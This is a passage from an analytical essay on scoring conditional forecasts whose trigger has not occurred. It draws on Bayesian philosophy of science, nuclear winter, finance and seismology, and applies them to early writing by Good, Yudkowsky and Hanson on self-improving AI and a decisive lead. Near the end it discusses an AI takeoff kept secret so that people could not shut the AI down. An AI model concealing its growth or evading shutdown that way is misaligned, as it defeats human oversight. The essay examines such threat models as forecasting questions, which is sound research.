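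Quine held that a determined believer can keep any claim by changing enough others. Laudan objected in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that saving a claim this way can be logically possible and still be unreasonable. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) likewise separates the logical problem from the one that scientists usually face. Logic alone cannot determine which assumption is wrong, but scientists often know enough about the individual assumptions to suspect one more than another.

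### Apportioning the blame

Bayesians try to calculate how much a failed prediction should lower the probability of each premise behind it. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, worked through a case from nineteenth-century astronomy. Astronomers had observed that the Moon was gradually speeding up, and Laplace seemed to have derived the effect from Newton's theory. Then Adams found an error in Laplace's mathematics, and the theory no longer matched the observations. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that neither tidal friction nor anything else was slowing the Earth's rotation enough to make the Moon appear to speed up.

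Dorling gave Newton's theory an initial probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary assumption 0.6. He estimated that rival theories explaining the effect without tides or similar influences deserved only about 2% of the probability an astronomer of the time would have given to all of Newton's rivals together. On these figures, the mismatch lowers the theory from 0.9 to 0.897 and the auxiliary assumption from 0.6 to 0.003. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.067, so nearly all the loss still falls on the auxiliary assumption, even though it started as the more probable premise. Newton's theory loses so little because almost none of its rivals could explain the observation either.

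Marx's theory had no such protection. He predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, and they rose. Rival theories had led people to expect a rise, so Dorling concluded that the failed prediction severely damaged Marx's theory and not just an auxiliary assumption.

Whether a missing trigger resembles the Moon or Marx depends on what one counts as the theory. If the theory is only that self-improvement would give one project a decisive lead, people who accept it and people who reject it may have expected self-improvement equally soon. In that case, the wait counts against their shared view about timing and doesn't favor either side. But if the theory is that a handful of people with ordinary computers could start the process and then get ahead of the rest of the world, the wait counts against it, as it did against Marx's theory, because rival theories on which AI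 takes vast resources made a long wait likely.

Dorling's calculation also assumes that the theory and the auxiliary assumption are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the other. He thought one could usually ensure this by defining the auxiliary assumption narrowly enough. People disagree about whether independence holds in the AI case. If the date of the trigger and the size of the lead both depend on how much computing power AI needs, they are not independent, and the computing requirement has to be a separate premise.

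In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a simpler calculation. It isolates the blame that a hypothesis h deserves merely because h and an auxiliary assumption a cannot both be true:

new P(h) = P(h) × [1 − P(a|h)] / [1 − P(h) × P(a|h)].

If h starts at 0.6 and a at 0.9, and they are independent, Strevens's formula lowers h to 0.13 and a only to 0.78. From the same starting figures, Dorling's method put nearly all the blame on a. The two results are compatible because Strevens deliberately left out of his formula anything else that the observation reveals. In the Moon's case this omission matters a great deal, because the observation also counted against most of the rivals to h. A forecaster who applied the formula to a missing trigger would leave out how well rival views of AI explain the wait. He would also overstate the failure, because eighteen years without the trigger make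 a 10% yearly rate doubtful but do not rule it out.

The main objection to all such calculations is that nobody knows how to measure the probabilities they depend on. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, asked what the probability of Uranus's orbit would be if there were seven planets and Newton's theory were false. If the answer is only someone's degree of belief, he argued, the calculation gives other people no reason to assign blame the same way. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, likewise argued that the Bayesian approach fails to show which hypothesis scientists should reject. In her view, scientists solve the problem by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. Even Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesian methods, doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos.

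Sober's own method avoids initial probabilities and uses only the probability of the observation under each combination of hypotheses. In his example, a patient called Newman tests positive for tuberculosis, and nobody knows which of two test kits the laboratory used. The result favours tuberculosis by about 499 to 1 if the kit came from one maker and by 198 to 1 if it came from the other. But if nobody can estimate how likely Newman was to have the disease before the test, the result gives no information about which kit the laboratory used.

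The same method can compare the two trigger rates. Eighteen years without the trigger have a probability of 0.698 at a rate of 2% a year and 0.165 at 10%, so they favour the lower rate by 4.2 to 1. These probabilities don't depend on what would happen after the trigger, so the eighteen years alone are no evidence about a decisive lead. A critic who infers something about the lead from the rate has to argue separately that the two are connected.

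### Where the two sides part

One can argue that a missing trigger is no evidence for or against the model, because knowing what an event would do is often easier than knowing when it will happen. A chemist can be certain that a room full of gas will explode if someone strikes a match, and have no idea when anyone will. Even setting aside the possibility that a catastrophic trigger might leave nobody to record it, the absence of self-improvement so far is equally probable whether it would produce a decisive lead or a close race, provided it would begin at the same rate in both cases. A forecaster who gave no dates, or a very wide range of them, also loses little credibility when the trigger doesn't occur.

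People who treat a missing trigger as strong evidence can point to what some forecasters believed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists the failed dates of 2001 and Yudkowsky's 2008 basement scenario, which also assumed that the team would need little computing power, as examples of overconfidence. One belief could account for both. If AI needs only a few clever people, ordinary computers and a missing insight, someone might find the insight in almost any year, and the finders would have no rivals close behind. If it needs huge data centres and thousands of engineers, it should take longer to arrive, and the organisations able to build it will probably have competitors of similar size. A long wait makes the second case more probable and a decisive lead less probable.

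The review is a limited guide to Yudkowsky's whole record. By its own account, its examples are cherry-picked and a fuller survey would look better for him. He has also disowned his work from before 2003. His failed forecasts of dates matter most to readers who accepted his conditional forecast because they trusted his judgement of AI, since they relied on that judgement for both. They matter much less to a reader who has checked the argument for a decisive lead step by step.

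The two sides therefore disagree about whether the probability of a decisive lead depends on AI being cheap to build. One could ask a forecaster, "If you learned that self-improvement could begin only in data centres that a few of the richest companies can afford, would you still give a decisive lead 0.9?" A forecaster who would keep the number can fairly say that a delay caused by the cost of AI does not affect it, but must support the number with an argument that also works for expensive AI. If the forecaster would lower the number, cheap AI is a shared assumption, and the years without a trigger are evidence against the conditional, as they were in the example with two rates.

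Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that each side write down formal curves for the return on an AI's investment in improving itself, then state which assumptions it thought history had falsified. If a forecaster derived both the date and the lead from one such curve, others could see how much the two forecasts had in common. They could also follow Mayo's advice and test the suspect premise separately, since they could find out how much computing power and how many people AI requires whether or not the trigger had occurred.

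## How nuclear strategy, finance and seismology grade untriggered theories

Nuclear strategists, financial regulators and seismologists also rely on theories about events that rarely or never happen. Since they cannot wait for the event, they test individual premises, study smaller events of the same kind, or publish forecasts of events common enough to score. Occasionally they get a partial trigger, an event that resembles the one in the theory but is much smaller or lacks some of its features. The burning of Kuwait's oil wells in 1991 was a partial trigger for the theory of nuclear winter, and scientists disagreed about what it had tested.

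### Deterrence and the absence of nuclear war

According to the theory of nuclear deterrence, a state will not launch a nuclear attack on an opponent that could still retaliate catastrophically. Supporters count it as a success that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the record would look the same if neither superpower had ever wanted to attack, or if both had been lucky. Testing the theory requires an occasion when a leader would have attacked if not for the threat of retaliation, and historians can seldom identify one.

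The absence of nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 puts a rough upper limit on the yearly risk. By the same calculation as for trigger rates, 77 years without nuclear war have a probability of 46% if the risk is 1% a year and 93% if it is 0.1%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, although the chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years would be 63% at the higher risk and 10% at the lower. The record is better evidence against high risks, since it would have had a probability of only 5% at 3.8% a year. These figures assume a constant risk, which is hard to believe of a period that includes the Cuban missile crisis, and they don't show whether deterrence kept the risk down.

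Near misses let analysts divide the path to war into steps and count how often the early ones have happened. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman counted three events in fifty years that could have set off a major nuclear crisis, one of which did, in Cuba in 1962. He then guessed that such a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that its use had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to all-out war. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of all-out war between 0.02% and 0.5%. This 25-fold gap comes entirely from the two steps for which Hellman had no cases to count.

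People also disagree about what a near miss shows. Petrov's decision is evidence that the warning system could fail and that a person could catch the failure. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used accidents in the American nuclear forces to compare the theory that backup systems can make serious accidents extremely rare with the theory that backups in a complex system create new ways to fail. He found support for the second. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, which it had been watching so that commanders would know whether a loss of contact meant an attack. Such cases test a premise about safety procedures, but they don't show how a leader would respond to a real attack.

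Political scientists have also studied conventional deterrence, where failures are common. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which a state tried to deter an attack on another state, and counted 31 successes. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein re-examined the cases and accepted only ten as genuine attempts at deterrence, often because they doubted that the supposed attacker had meant to attack. The two pairs disagreed about whether the trigger had occurred, even though the crises were long over and they had archives to consult.

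### Nuclear winter

The theory of nuclear winter holds that if deterrence failed, burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and cool the Earth for years. According to Robock, Xia and Mian in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (2026), a war between the United States and Russia could put 150 million tonnes of black smoke into the stratosphere. In simulations of a war between India and Pakistan, the figure is 5 million tonnes. One group of crop modellers found that this much smoke would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year.

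Nobody can test theories about the environmental effects of nuclear war by starting one, so scientists study each step separately. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, traces a chain from the explosions to the fires, the rise of the smoke, the change in climate, and the damage to ecosystems and societies. Each step adds to the uncertainty from earlier steps. The height of the smoke matters especially because rain removes most smoke from the lower atmosphere within about a week, while smoke in the stratosphere can stay for years. Smoke can climb there partly by self-lofting, in which soot absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which then rises and carries the soot with it.

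In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco, who had helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, warned of serious effects on the climate. The Los Angeles Times' *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), which the Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) attributes to Sagan, said that smoke might cover 20% to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere. Even if it covered only South Asia, summer frosts could destroy rice crops. The essay called this uncertain but likely enough to affect war plans. Sagan was less cautious on television. According to Discover (1992), he compared the effects to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which caused "the year without a summer", and called widespread suffering in South Asia "in the cards".

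Other forecasters expected much smaller effects. *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted* reported that the British Meteorological Office and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected little change in global temperatures, though perhaps considerable cooling nearby. While the wells burned, Browning, Allam and Ballard (*Environmental effects from burning oil wells in Kuwait*, 1991) predicted that the smoke would stay in the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere. They expected daytime temperatures to fall by about 10°C within 200 kilometres of the fires, and any change in the Asian monsoon to stay within its normal variation.

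The retreating Iraqi army set fire to more than 600 wells and other oil facilities. In May and June, Hobbs and Radke, in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, measured the smoke from two aircraft. It absorbed 75% to 80% of the sunlight over parts of the Persian Gulf, and Bahrain had its coldest May in 35 years, about 4°C below normal. But they found no smoke above 6 kilometres, well below the stratosphere, which began there at about 13 kilometres. They concluded that the effects on the global climate were probably insignificant. The Dallas Morning News reported that the monsoon rains were as strong as ever, and one Livermore scientist thought the smoke might even have strengthened them.

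Some sceptics had been right for the wrong reasons. In the Los Angeles Times' *'Nuclear Winter' Fears Unfounded*, a drilling engineer predicted that at worst 1 to 2 million barrels of oil would burn each day. Hobbs and Radke put the actual figure at about 4.6 million, more than twice his worst case. The feared change in climate still did not occur.

### Was Kuwait a fair test?

Sagan's forecast about Kuwait is easy to grade because its trigger, a massive fire in the Kuwaiti oilfields, happened and the predicted harm to Asia did not follow. It is harder to say how much this counts against nuclear winter. Turco told Discover that comparisons with nuclear winter were "irrelevant", because the fires produced less than 1% as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war. But he had scaled down his nuclear winter methods to make his own forecast for Kuwait, which was that the Middle East would cool by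 up to 5 degrees on average and a thin layer of smoke would spread over the whole Northern Hemisphere. That forecast's failure is evidence against the methods, despite the difference in scale.

Hobbs and Radke compared their measurements with the assumptions behind nuclear winter, which makes it possible to grade the premises separately.

| Premise | Assumed for nuclear winter | Found in Kuwait | What follows |
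|---|---|---|---|
| Burning oil turns much of its carbon into soot | 3–10%, average 6% | 1.6% and 2.8% from burning pools; 0.3–0.6% in the combined plumes | Assumption probably too high |
| Smoke absorbs most of the light it intercepts | It scatters 60–65% and absorbs the rest | It scattered 50–60% | Kuwait's smoke absorbed slightly more than assumed |
| Rain removes only part of the smoke quickly | Half at once in early studies; 10–25% in a later one | Clouds and rain probably removed it within days | Evidence against long-lasting smoke at low altitude |
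| Fires and sunlight lift smoke very high | Enough reaches high altitudes to spread worldwide | None found above 6 km | Untested for burning cities |
| Thick smoke cools the ground | Severe cooling over continents | Marked cooling around the Gulf | Borne out locally |

The first premise looks wrong, but correcting it lowers the theory's soot total by only about a fifth. Burning petroleum supplied about 34% of the soot in the nuclear winter calculations, and the correction replaces their assumed average of 6% with 2.2%, the midpoint of the two pool fires. The results on rain are hard to transfer to cities, because about 30% of the combined plume's mass was salt, mostly from brine that came up with the oil, and water condensed readily on the particles.

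The height of the smoke is the main difficulty. Kuwait's fires burned at separate wells, and Hobbs and Radke found the fires were not intense enough to push smoke through the layers of stable air above them. A burning city would release far more heat per square kilometre. Kuwait therefore refuted the forecasts that smoke from its wells would rise high, but did not show how high smoke from a firestorm would rise.

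Whether the Kuwait fires were a fair test of nuclear winter theory depends on what the theory implied about them beforehand. Suppose someone who accepted the theory should have given serious effects across Asia a probability of 0.7, and someone who rejected it 0.1. The absence of such effects then has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, which is 3 to 1 evidence against the theory. If supporters should have given only 0.15, the absence is very weak evidence, because the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.9. Sagan's public warnings suggest a figure closer to 0.7. He and Turco could not fairly switch to 0.15 after the fires, but a supporter who had said beforehand that oil wells burn too weakly to cause such effects could fairly use it.

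Wildfires have since provided a better test of how smoke rises. CIRES, an environmental research institute in Colorado, describes a smoke cloud from 2017 wildfires that climbed to 23 kilometres as its soot absorbed sunlight, and lasted almost nine months. Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher* presented the cloud as confirming the climate risk from even a small nuclear war. The cloud bears out self-lofting, the mechanism that barely worked in Kuwait, but it doesn't show how much soot a burning city would produce.

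Australia's fires of 2019 and 2020 also produced smoke that rose by self-lofting, from 14 to 30 kilometres. The National Academies committee estimated that about a quarter of the fires' smoke reached the stratosphere, with a margin of error nearly as large as the estimate. Researchers reproduced the smoke's rise by assuming that it was about 2.5% soot. Some simulations of nuclear war had assumed pure soot, which would climb faster and last longer. The fires therefore supported the nuclear winter premise that smoke can loft itself, but made the assumption of pure soot look extreme.

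Scientists still disagree about the step that Kuwait left open, which is whether a large mass of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Ross, in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), reports that most studies agree the climate would cool substantially if it did. University scientists tend to expect severe effects, and scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories tend not to. Robock and colleagues think the danger is well established, but they agree that how cities would burn is a key unknown. Thirty-five years after Kuwait, the argument has narrowed to a few steps that further experiments and observations can address.

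### The peso problem

From 1954 to 1976, the Mexican government kept the peso at 12.5 to the US dollar. Mexican deposits paid more interest than American ones, but many investors passed them up because they feared a devaluation. In August 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it soon lost more than a third of its value. Economists now speak of a "peso problem" when prices reflect a feared event that doesn't occur in the period under study.

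Suppose investors see a 5% chance each year that a currency will lose 40% of its value. Their expected loss is 2% a year, so they will want about two percentage points of extra interest. There is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a devaluation. A researcher with ten years of data will therefore probably see only the extra interest, and may conclude that investors are irrational even though they judged the risk correctly.

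Economists can use the same reasoning to defend almost any theory of prices, because they can always attribute a puzzling return to a disaster that has not happened yet. Robert Barro tried to limit this freedom in 2006 by looking for disasters in other countries. He found 60 economic collapses in the twentieth century among 35 countries, or about 1.7% per country per year, and showed that a risk of this size could explain much of the extra return that shares earn over safe bonds. To do this, he had to assume that American investors faced roughly the same risks that Germans and Japanese had faced, including war.

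Craig Burnside and three colleagues tested the excuse more directly in 2011. In the carry trade, investors borrow in a currency with low interest rates and lend in one with high rates. If the profits only compensate them for the risk of a crash, the cost of insuring against one should use up those profits. The researchers calculated what investors would have earned had they bought currency options to cap their losses, and found that the insured trade was about as profitable as the uninsured one. Fear of enormous losses therefore could not explain the profits. They thought a peso problem might still exist, but only if the feared losses were moderate and came when investors could least afford them.

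### Stress tests and loss limits

A bank stress test is an explicit conditional forecast. A regulator specifies a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and estimates how much each bank would lose. The scenario almost never happens as written, and even a close match may not settle whether the estimate was right. In February 2020 the US Federal Reserve published a scenario in which unemployment rose to 10%. Two months later the pandemic pushed it above 14%. The large banks survived, but the government had given households and businesses enormous sums that the scenario did not include. Although the trigger had occurred, nobody could say what the banks would have lost without that help.

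Stress tests can also omit the step that fails. In July 2011 the Belgian-French bank Dexia easily passed a European test of whether banks had enough capital to absorb losses. In October, governments had to break it up because other institutions had stopped lending it the short-term funds it depended on. The test had not examined whether Dexia could keep borrowing.

Banks can check their forecasts of ordinary trading losses much more often. A common measure, value at risk, is a loss that the bank's model expects it to exceed on only a small share of days, say 1%. In 1995 the economist Paul Kupiec proposed a way to test such limits. If losses exceed the limit on x of n days, and the model's stated rate is p, one calculates

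LR = 2 ln { [(x/n)^x (1 − x/n)^(n−x)] / [p^x (1 − p)^(n−x)] }.

This test compares how well the observed breach rate and the stated rate fit the record. A value above 3.84 is grounds for rejecting the model, because a correct model should produce one only about 5% of the time in a long enough record. With a 1% limit and 250 trading days, the bank should expect 2.5 breaches a year. The model passes with six breaches, which give a value of 3.6, but fails with seven, which give 5.5.

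A year of data is weak evidence even for this modest claim. If the true rate is 2%, twice what the bank says, the test will detect the error only about one year in four. The test also ignores the size and timing of the losses. In a 2002 study of six large American banks, Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien found that breaches were generally rare, but were often large and came close together, during the financial turmoil of 1998. A bank can therefore have a good record on ordinary days even if its model works poorly in a crisis.

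### Earthquakes

Seismologists widely accept that the slow movement of the Earth's plates strains a fault until it slips, and that the strain then builds up again. If a fault slipped at regular intervals, they could forecast the next earthquake from the dates of earlier ones. But most faults produce large earthquakes centuries apart, so no one can watch the same fault long enough to test such a forecast.

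Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas Fault in California, seemed to be an exception. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. William Bakun and Allan Lindh treated the 1934 earthquake as premature and forecast in 1985 that the next would come around 1988, with a 95% probability that it would occur before 1993. The US Geological Survey installed instruments around the fault, but the earthquake did not come until 28 September 2004.

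The 2004 earthquake matched the forecast in place and size, but the forecast date was badly wrong. Two other expectations also failed. The previous two earthquakes had each come 17 minutes after a strong foreshock and had spread southeast along the fault, but the 2004 earthquake had no such foreshock and spread northwest. The instruments recorded no clear warning, which was a useful result because some scientists had hoped that close monitoring would reveal one.

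The seismologist James Savage had already criticised the forecast in 1993. He argued that the 95% probability held only if the regular-earthquake model was correct, and that the forecasters had not allowed enough for other explanations of the six earthquake dates. If they had given the regular model a probability of 70%, and the alternatives had implied a 30% chance of an earthquake by 1993, their overall forecast would have been 76%.

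Seismologists can pool data from many faults instead of waiting for one to rupture. In 1979 researchers mapped the earthquake potential of zones around the Pacific, assuming that places without a recent large earthquake were the most dangerous. Yan Kagan and David Jackson checked the map in 1991 and found that large earthquakes had struck more often in the recently active zones. They could reject the assumption after about a decade because dozens of zones had served as separate tests.

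The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group, has made this kind of test routine. Researchers submit their forecasts or software in advance, and a testing centre compares the results with later earthquakes, so nobody can adjust a model once the outcome is known. The group grew out of an experiment in California that ran from 2006 to 2010. Each team divided the state into small cells and forecast how many earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.95 would occur in each. Thirty-one such earthquakes occurred, and the most successful forecast assumed that they would cluster where many smaller earthquakes had occurred before. This shows that the method works for moderate earthquakes, but most of the danger comes from much larger ones, and California has few or none of those in five years.

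Aftershock forecasts are the closest successful parallel to a conditional forecast about AI. The trigger is an earthquake, and seismologists forecast what will follow it. Fusakichi Omori found in 1894 that aftershocks become less frequent roughly in proportion to the time since the main shock, so the tenth day has about a tenth as many as the first. In California, around 5% of earthquakes are followed within a week by a larger one nearby. A forecaster who gives that probability after each of 200 earthquakes should see about ten larger ones. If there are twenty, the forecast is almost certainly too low.

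A single case can't show whether a forecast's probability was accurate. In October 1992, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Parkfield led officials to announce a 37% chance that the long-awaited earthquake would strike within 72 hours. It did not come. The forecast could still have been sound, because no earthquake follows an accurate 37% forecast 63% of the time. Seismologists would have needed many alerts of the same kind to find out.

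### What carries over to a one-time event

Testing premises separately is the safest of these methods to apply to recursive self-improvement, because many of the premises don't depend on whether it has begun. However, everyone may overlook the step that matters, as the regulators did with Dexia. The results are also easy to combine badly. If a decisive lead requires six steps, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability of all six is 0.53 if the steps are independent, but it could be as high as 0.9 if they all depend on a single underlying fact. Separate tests don't show which case applies.

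A partial trigger for self-improvement might be an AI that speeds up some AI research but still depends on people for the rest. Forecasters would need to say beforehand how such a system should affect the gap between laboratories. Otherwise, they could call the test decisive or irrelevant after seeing the result. The result is harder to interpret if the theory involves a threshold, such as the one Fermi calculated for his uranium pile, because a partial trigger that has no effect may only mean that the threshold hasn't been reached.

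Small leads in AI are common, so a forecaster who predicted how many months rivals would need to match each new model could build a track record in a few years. But that record would cover leads that people produced, while the forecast of a decisive lead is about one that an AI extends by improving itself. Seismologists can estimate the number of large earthquakes from the number of small ones because, in most regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. Nobody has found a similar rule that connects a six-month lead in AI with one that no rival can ever close.

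Recording forecasts in advance would prevent people from rewording them later, but one outcome cannot show whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate. Suppose self-improvement begins, and one forecaster had given a decisive lead a probability of 0.9 and another 0.3. If the lead appears, the result favours the first by 3 to 1. If it doesn't, it favours the second by 7 to 1. Either result provides some evidence, but much less than 200 aftershock forecasts do. Scoring the forecasts also requires agreement that the trigger has occurred. Seismologists have instruments that record the time and magnitude of every sizeable earthquake, but forecasters of self-improvement have not agreed on what to measure.

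## Whether the early forecasts were conditional as written

A forecaster can fairly call a premise untriggered only if the forecast included the condition before the outcome was known. Adding the condition afterwards makes a failed forecast look like one whose condition was never met. Political experts often do this, apparently in good faith, which is a reason to check what Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson wrote at the time.

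### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. By 2003 they had given him more than 82,000 probabilities, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In a 1999 article on some of the early cases, including the futures of the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada, he had reported that experts who were at least 80% confident were right only 45% of the time.

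In one part of the research, Tetlock asked experts for three numbers in advance: their confidence in their own view of the forces at work, the probability of an outcome if that view was right, and its probability if the main rival view was right. These numbers determine how much confidence an expert should lose if the outcome doesn't occur. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view, and puts the probability of an event at 0.9 if she is right and 0.3 if the rival view is right. If the event doesn't happen, her confidence should fall to 36%.

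Few experts moved that far. Tetlock called experts who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas "foxes". According to CXO Advisory's summary of the book, when they were wrong, hedgehogs changed their views by only 19% of the required amount and foxes by 59%. In the example above, a hedgehog would still be 72% confident and a fox 54%.

The experts gave several reasons for standing by their forecasts. Some said that the conditions for their forecast had never been met. For example, an economist who had predicted that rapid reform would make a country rich replied that its government had never really tried it. Others said that only their timing was off, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that the predicted outcome had almost occurred. The Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock gives two defences from experts on the Iraq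 War, "It almost went my way" and "It was the right mistake to make under the circumstances".

Tetlock accepted that any of these defences can be correct, but he became suspicious because experts used them unevenly. Those whose forecasts had come true seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong or that the conditions had not been met.

The texts on self-improving AI contain four kinds of claim. An explicit conditional can't be scored until its trigger occurs. A dated forecast fails if the date passes without the predicted event. An undated forecast that something will happen can come true but can never strictly fail. Anyone who seriously pursues a plan must think it has some chance of working, although the plan itself isn't a forecast.

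### Good's conditional and Good's date

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, quoted two passages from Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). In one, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, and wrote that there would "then unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. This is an explicit conditional with a probability close to 1. Its trigger is hard to meet, because an AI that outdoes most people at most tasks, or everyone at some tasks, would not qualify. Good also wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, on the further condition that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

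In the other passage, Good called it "more probable than not" that people would build the machine within the twentieth century. This forecast was unconditional, and it was wrong. If he meant a probability of 0.6, his penalty is 0.36. The forecast was only about whether the trigger would occur, so it has no bearing on his conditional forecast, which nobody has yet been able to test.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) also opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. That claim is too vague to grade because it has no date or stated condition, and "early" is undefined.

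Later writers also gave dates. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, outlined the case for believing that it would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. He explained in a later postscript that one could also outline a case against, and that he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability below one half, though many readers would take the original wording as a forecast. He weakened the claim long before its deadline, so he was not excusing a failed forecast. Neither 2030 nor 2033 has passed yet.

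### What Yudkowsky claimed in 2008

The posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky republished contain several kinds of claim, sometimes only days apart. On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that a fast, local increase in capability was likely "at some point in the development of Artificial Intelligence". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI, he thought, would become far smarter than anything else and would quickly produce technology that people would need decades to develop.

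This sentence has no "if" in it. Yudkowsky predicted that the jump would come, as well as what it would be like. He gave no date, so the years without a jump have not refuted him, but he can't call the forecast untriggered either, because he predicted the trigger too.

Yudkowsky's other posts also show that his forecast was conditional at the time. In June 2008 he objected to Hanson's single estimate for how fast the economy would grow after the next great innovation, arguing that the rate depended on what the innovation was. If it was a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would come to double about every seven years. If it was an AI that could redesign itself at every level, he expected far faster growth. Hanson noted in reply that Yudkowsky had given no date for such an AI that conflicted with Hanson's own timing. This suggests that Hanson did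 not read him as predicting an early start.

Yudkowsky also included the slow period before the trigger in his early forecasts, rather than adding it later to explain a delay. In December 2008 he compared a new AI to a baby and said it would stop improving almost at once if left to itself. Its programmers would have to improve it with ordinary human effort until it could make improvements large enough to lead to others. In a comment ten days later he guessed that this would take "some number of years".

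On 11 December he listed his positions without arguing for them, and two of them were explicit conditionals. One was that an AI that reaches a certain point becomes able to improve itself strongly and sustainably, and then rises to near the limits of its hardware. The other was that the rise would probably be fast by human standards "if it happens at all".

The same list contains his remark that the argument would hold for a two-year takeoff, although ten days earlier he had defined "fast" as weeks or hours. He reasoned that a 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 sequential steps in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century, and that this range is narrow compared with the speeds that are possible. A two-year takeoff would therefore contradict his forecast of 1 December without refuting his argument. He made the change long before any evidence could have forced him to, but quoting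 only the later version makes the original forecast look safer than it was.

The slower version also needs the premise that the takeoff can be kept secret for a long time, which a takeoff of a few hours would not need. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed a two-year takeoff after one year, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of.

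Yudkowsky's other writings of the period commit him to less. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a 2008 book chapter, he gave three reasons for assuming that an AI could make very large jumps. The assumption was cautious, it discouraged people from building AI they didn't understand, and he thought such jumps probable. Only the last is a forecast. He also wanted plans that could cope with an AI that stayed near human level for years, in cases where slow progress would be more dangerous. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he studied what self-improvement would yield but didn't say when it would begin.

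### Outcomes he ruled out

On 3 December 2008, Yudkowsky listed outcomes that should not happen if his analysis was right. One was an AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. This claim is conditional, because it applies only to an AI that is already improving itself.

Another was an AI that does little to modify itself, and whose programmers push it to roughly human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then slightly beyond, while its intelligence keeps rising smoothly without an explosion. He allowed that programmers might push an AI smoothly as far as average human ability, but he thought this unlikely and said it would count as a hit against him "to some degree".

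Yudkowsky predicted that AI would not get far past human level without recursive self-improvement, so nobody can defend that prediction by saying that recursive self-improvement has not begun. If programmers push AI that far by ordinary research, the absence of recursive self-improvement becomes evidence against him. A defender would have to argue that current AI is still below the level Yudkowsky had in mind, which is a testable claim about what AI can do.

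He also ruled out the future he thought Hanson expected, while warning that he might be describing a straw man. In that future, many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, none can do everything a person can, and the whole economy speeds up together. Part of this forecast needs no trigger either. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI with humanlike performance at, say, biological research that couldn't also learn many other jobs. He compared such an AI to a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers.

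His argument that one AI would keep its gains to itself has two conditions. He wrote that if an AI takeoff happened while every project's design was incompatible with the others, as in 2008, improvements would stay with the project that made them. If designs have become compatible, this argument no longer supports a decisive lead, even if a takeoff occurs.

Yudkowsky had a fallback forecast for the case where diverse AIs could share code and insights before any takeoff began. Human brains still could not adopt the improvements, he wrote, so the AIs would leave people behind together. That may be just as bad for humanity, but it is a different forecast, because the AIs as a group gain a decisive lead over people while no single project gains one over its rivals.

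### More than one trigger

On 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that recursive self-improvement was the biggest reason to expect a sudden jump, but "nowhere near being the only" one. He later described his case as a disjunction, meaning a set of separate reasons that do not all have to be true. People usually summarise the forecast as "if AI begins to improve itself, one project will pull far ahead," which mentions only self-improvement.

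Another reason was that general intelligence might become far more powerful once its last missing part is added. Yudkowsky thought the gap between humans and chimpanzees was slight evidence for this, since their brains have broadly similar anatomy. If he was right, programmers could add that part themselves, and the jump would come before any AI had improved itself.

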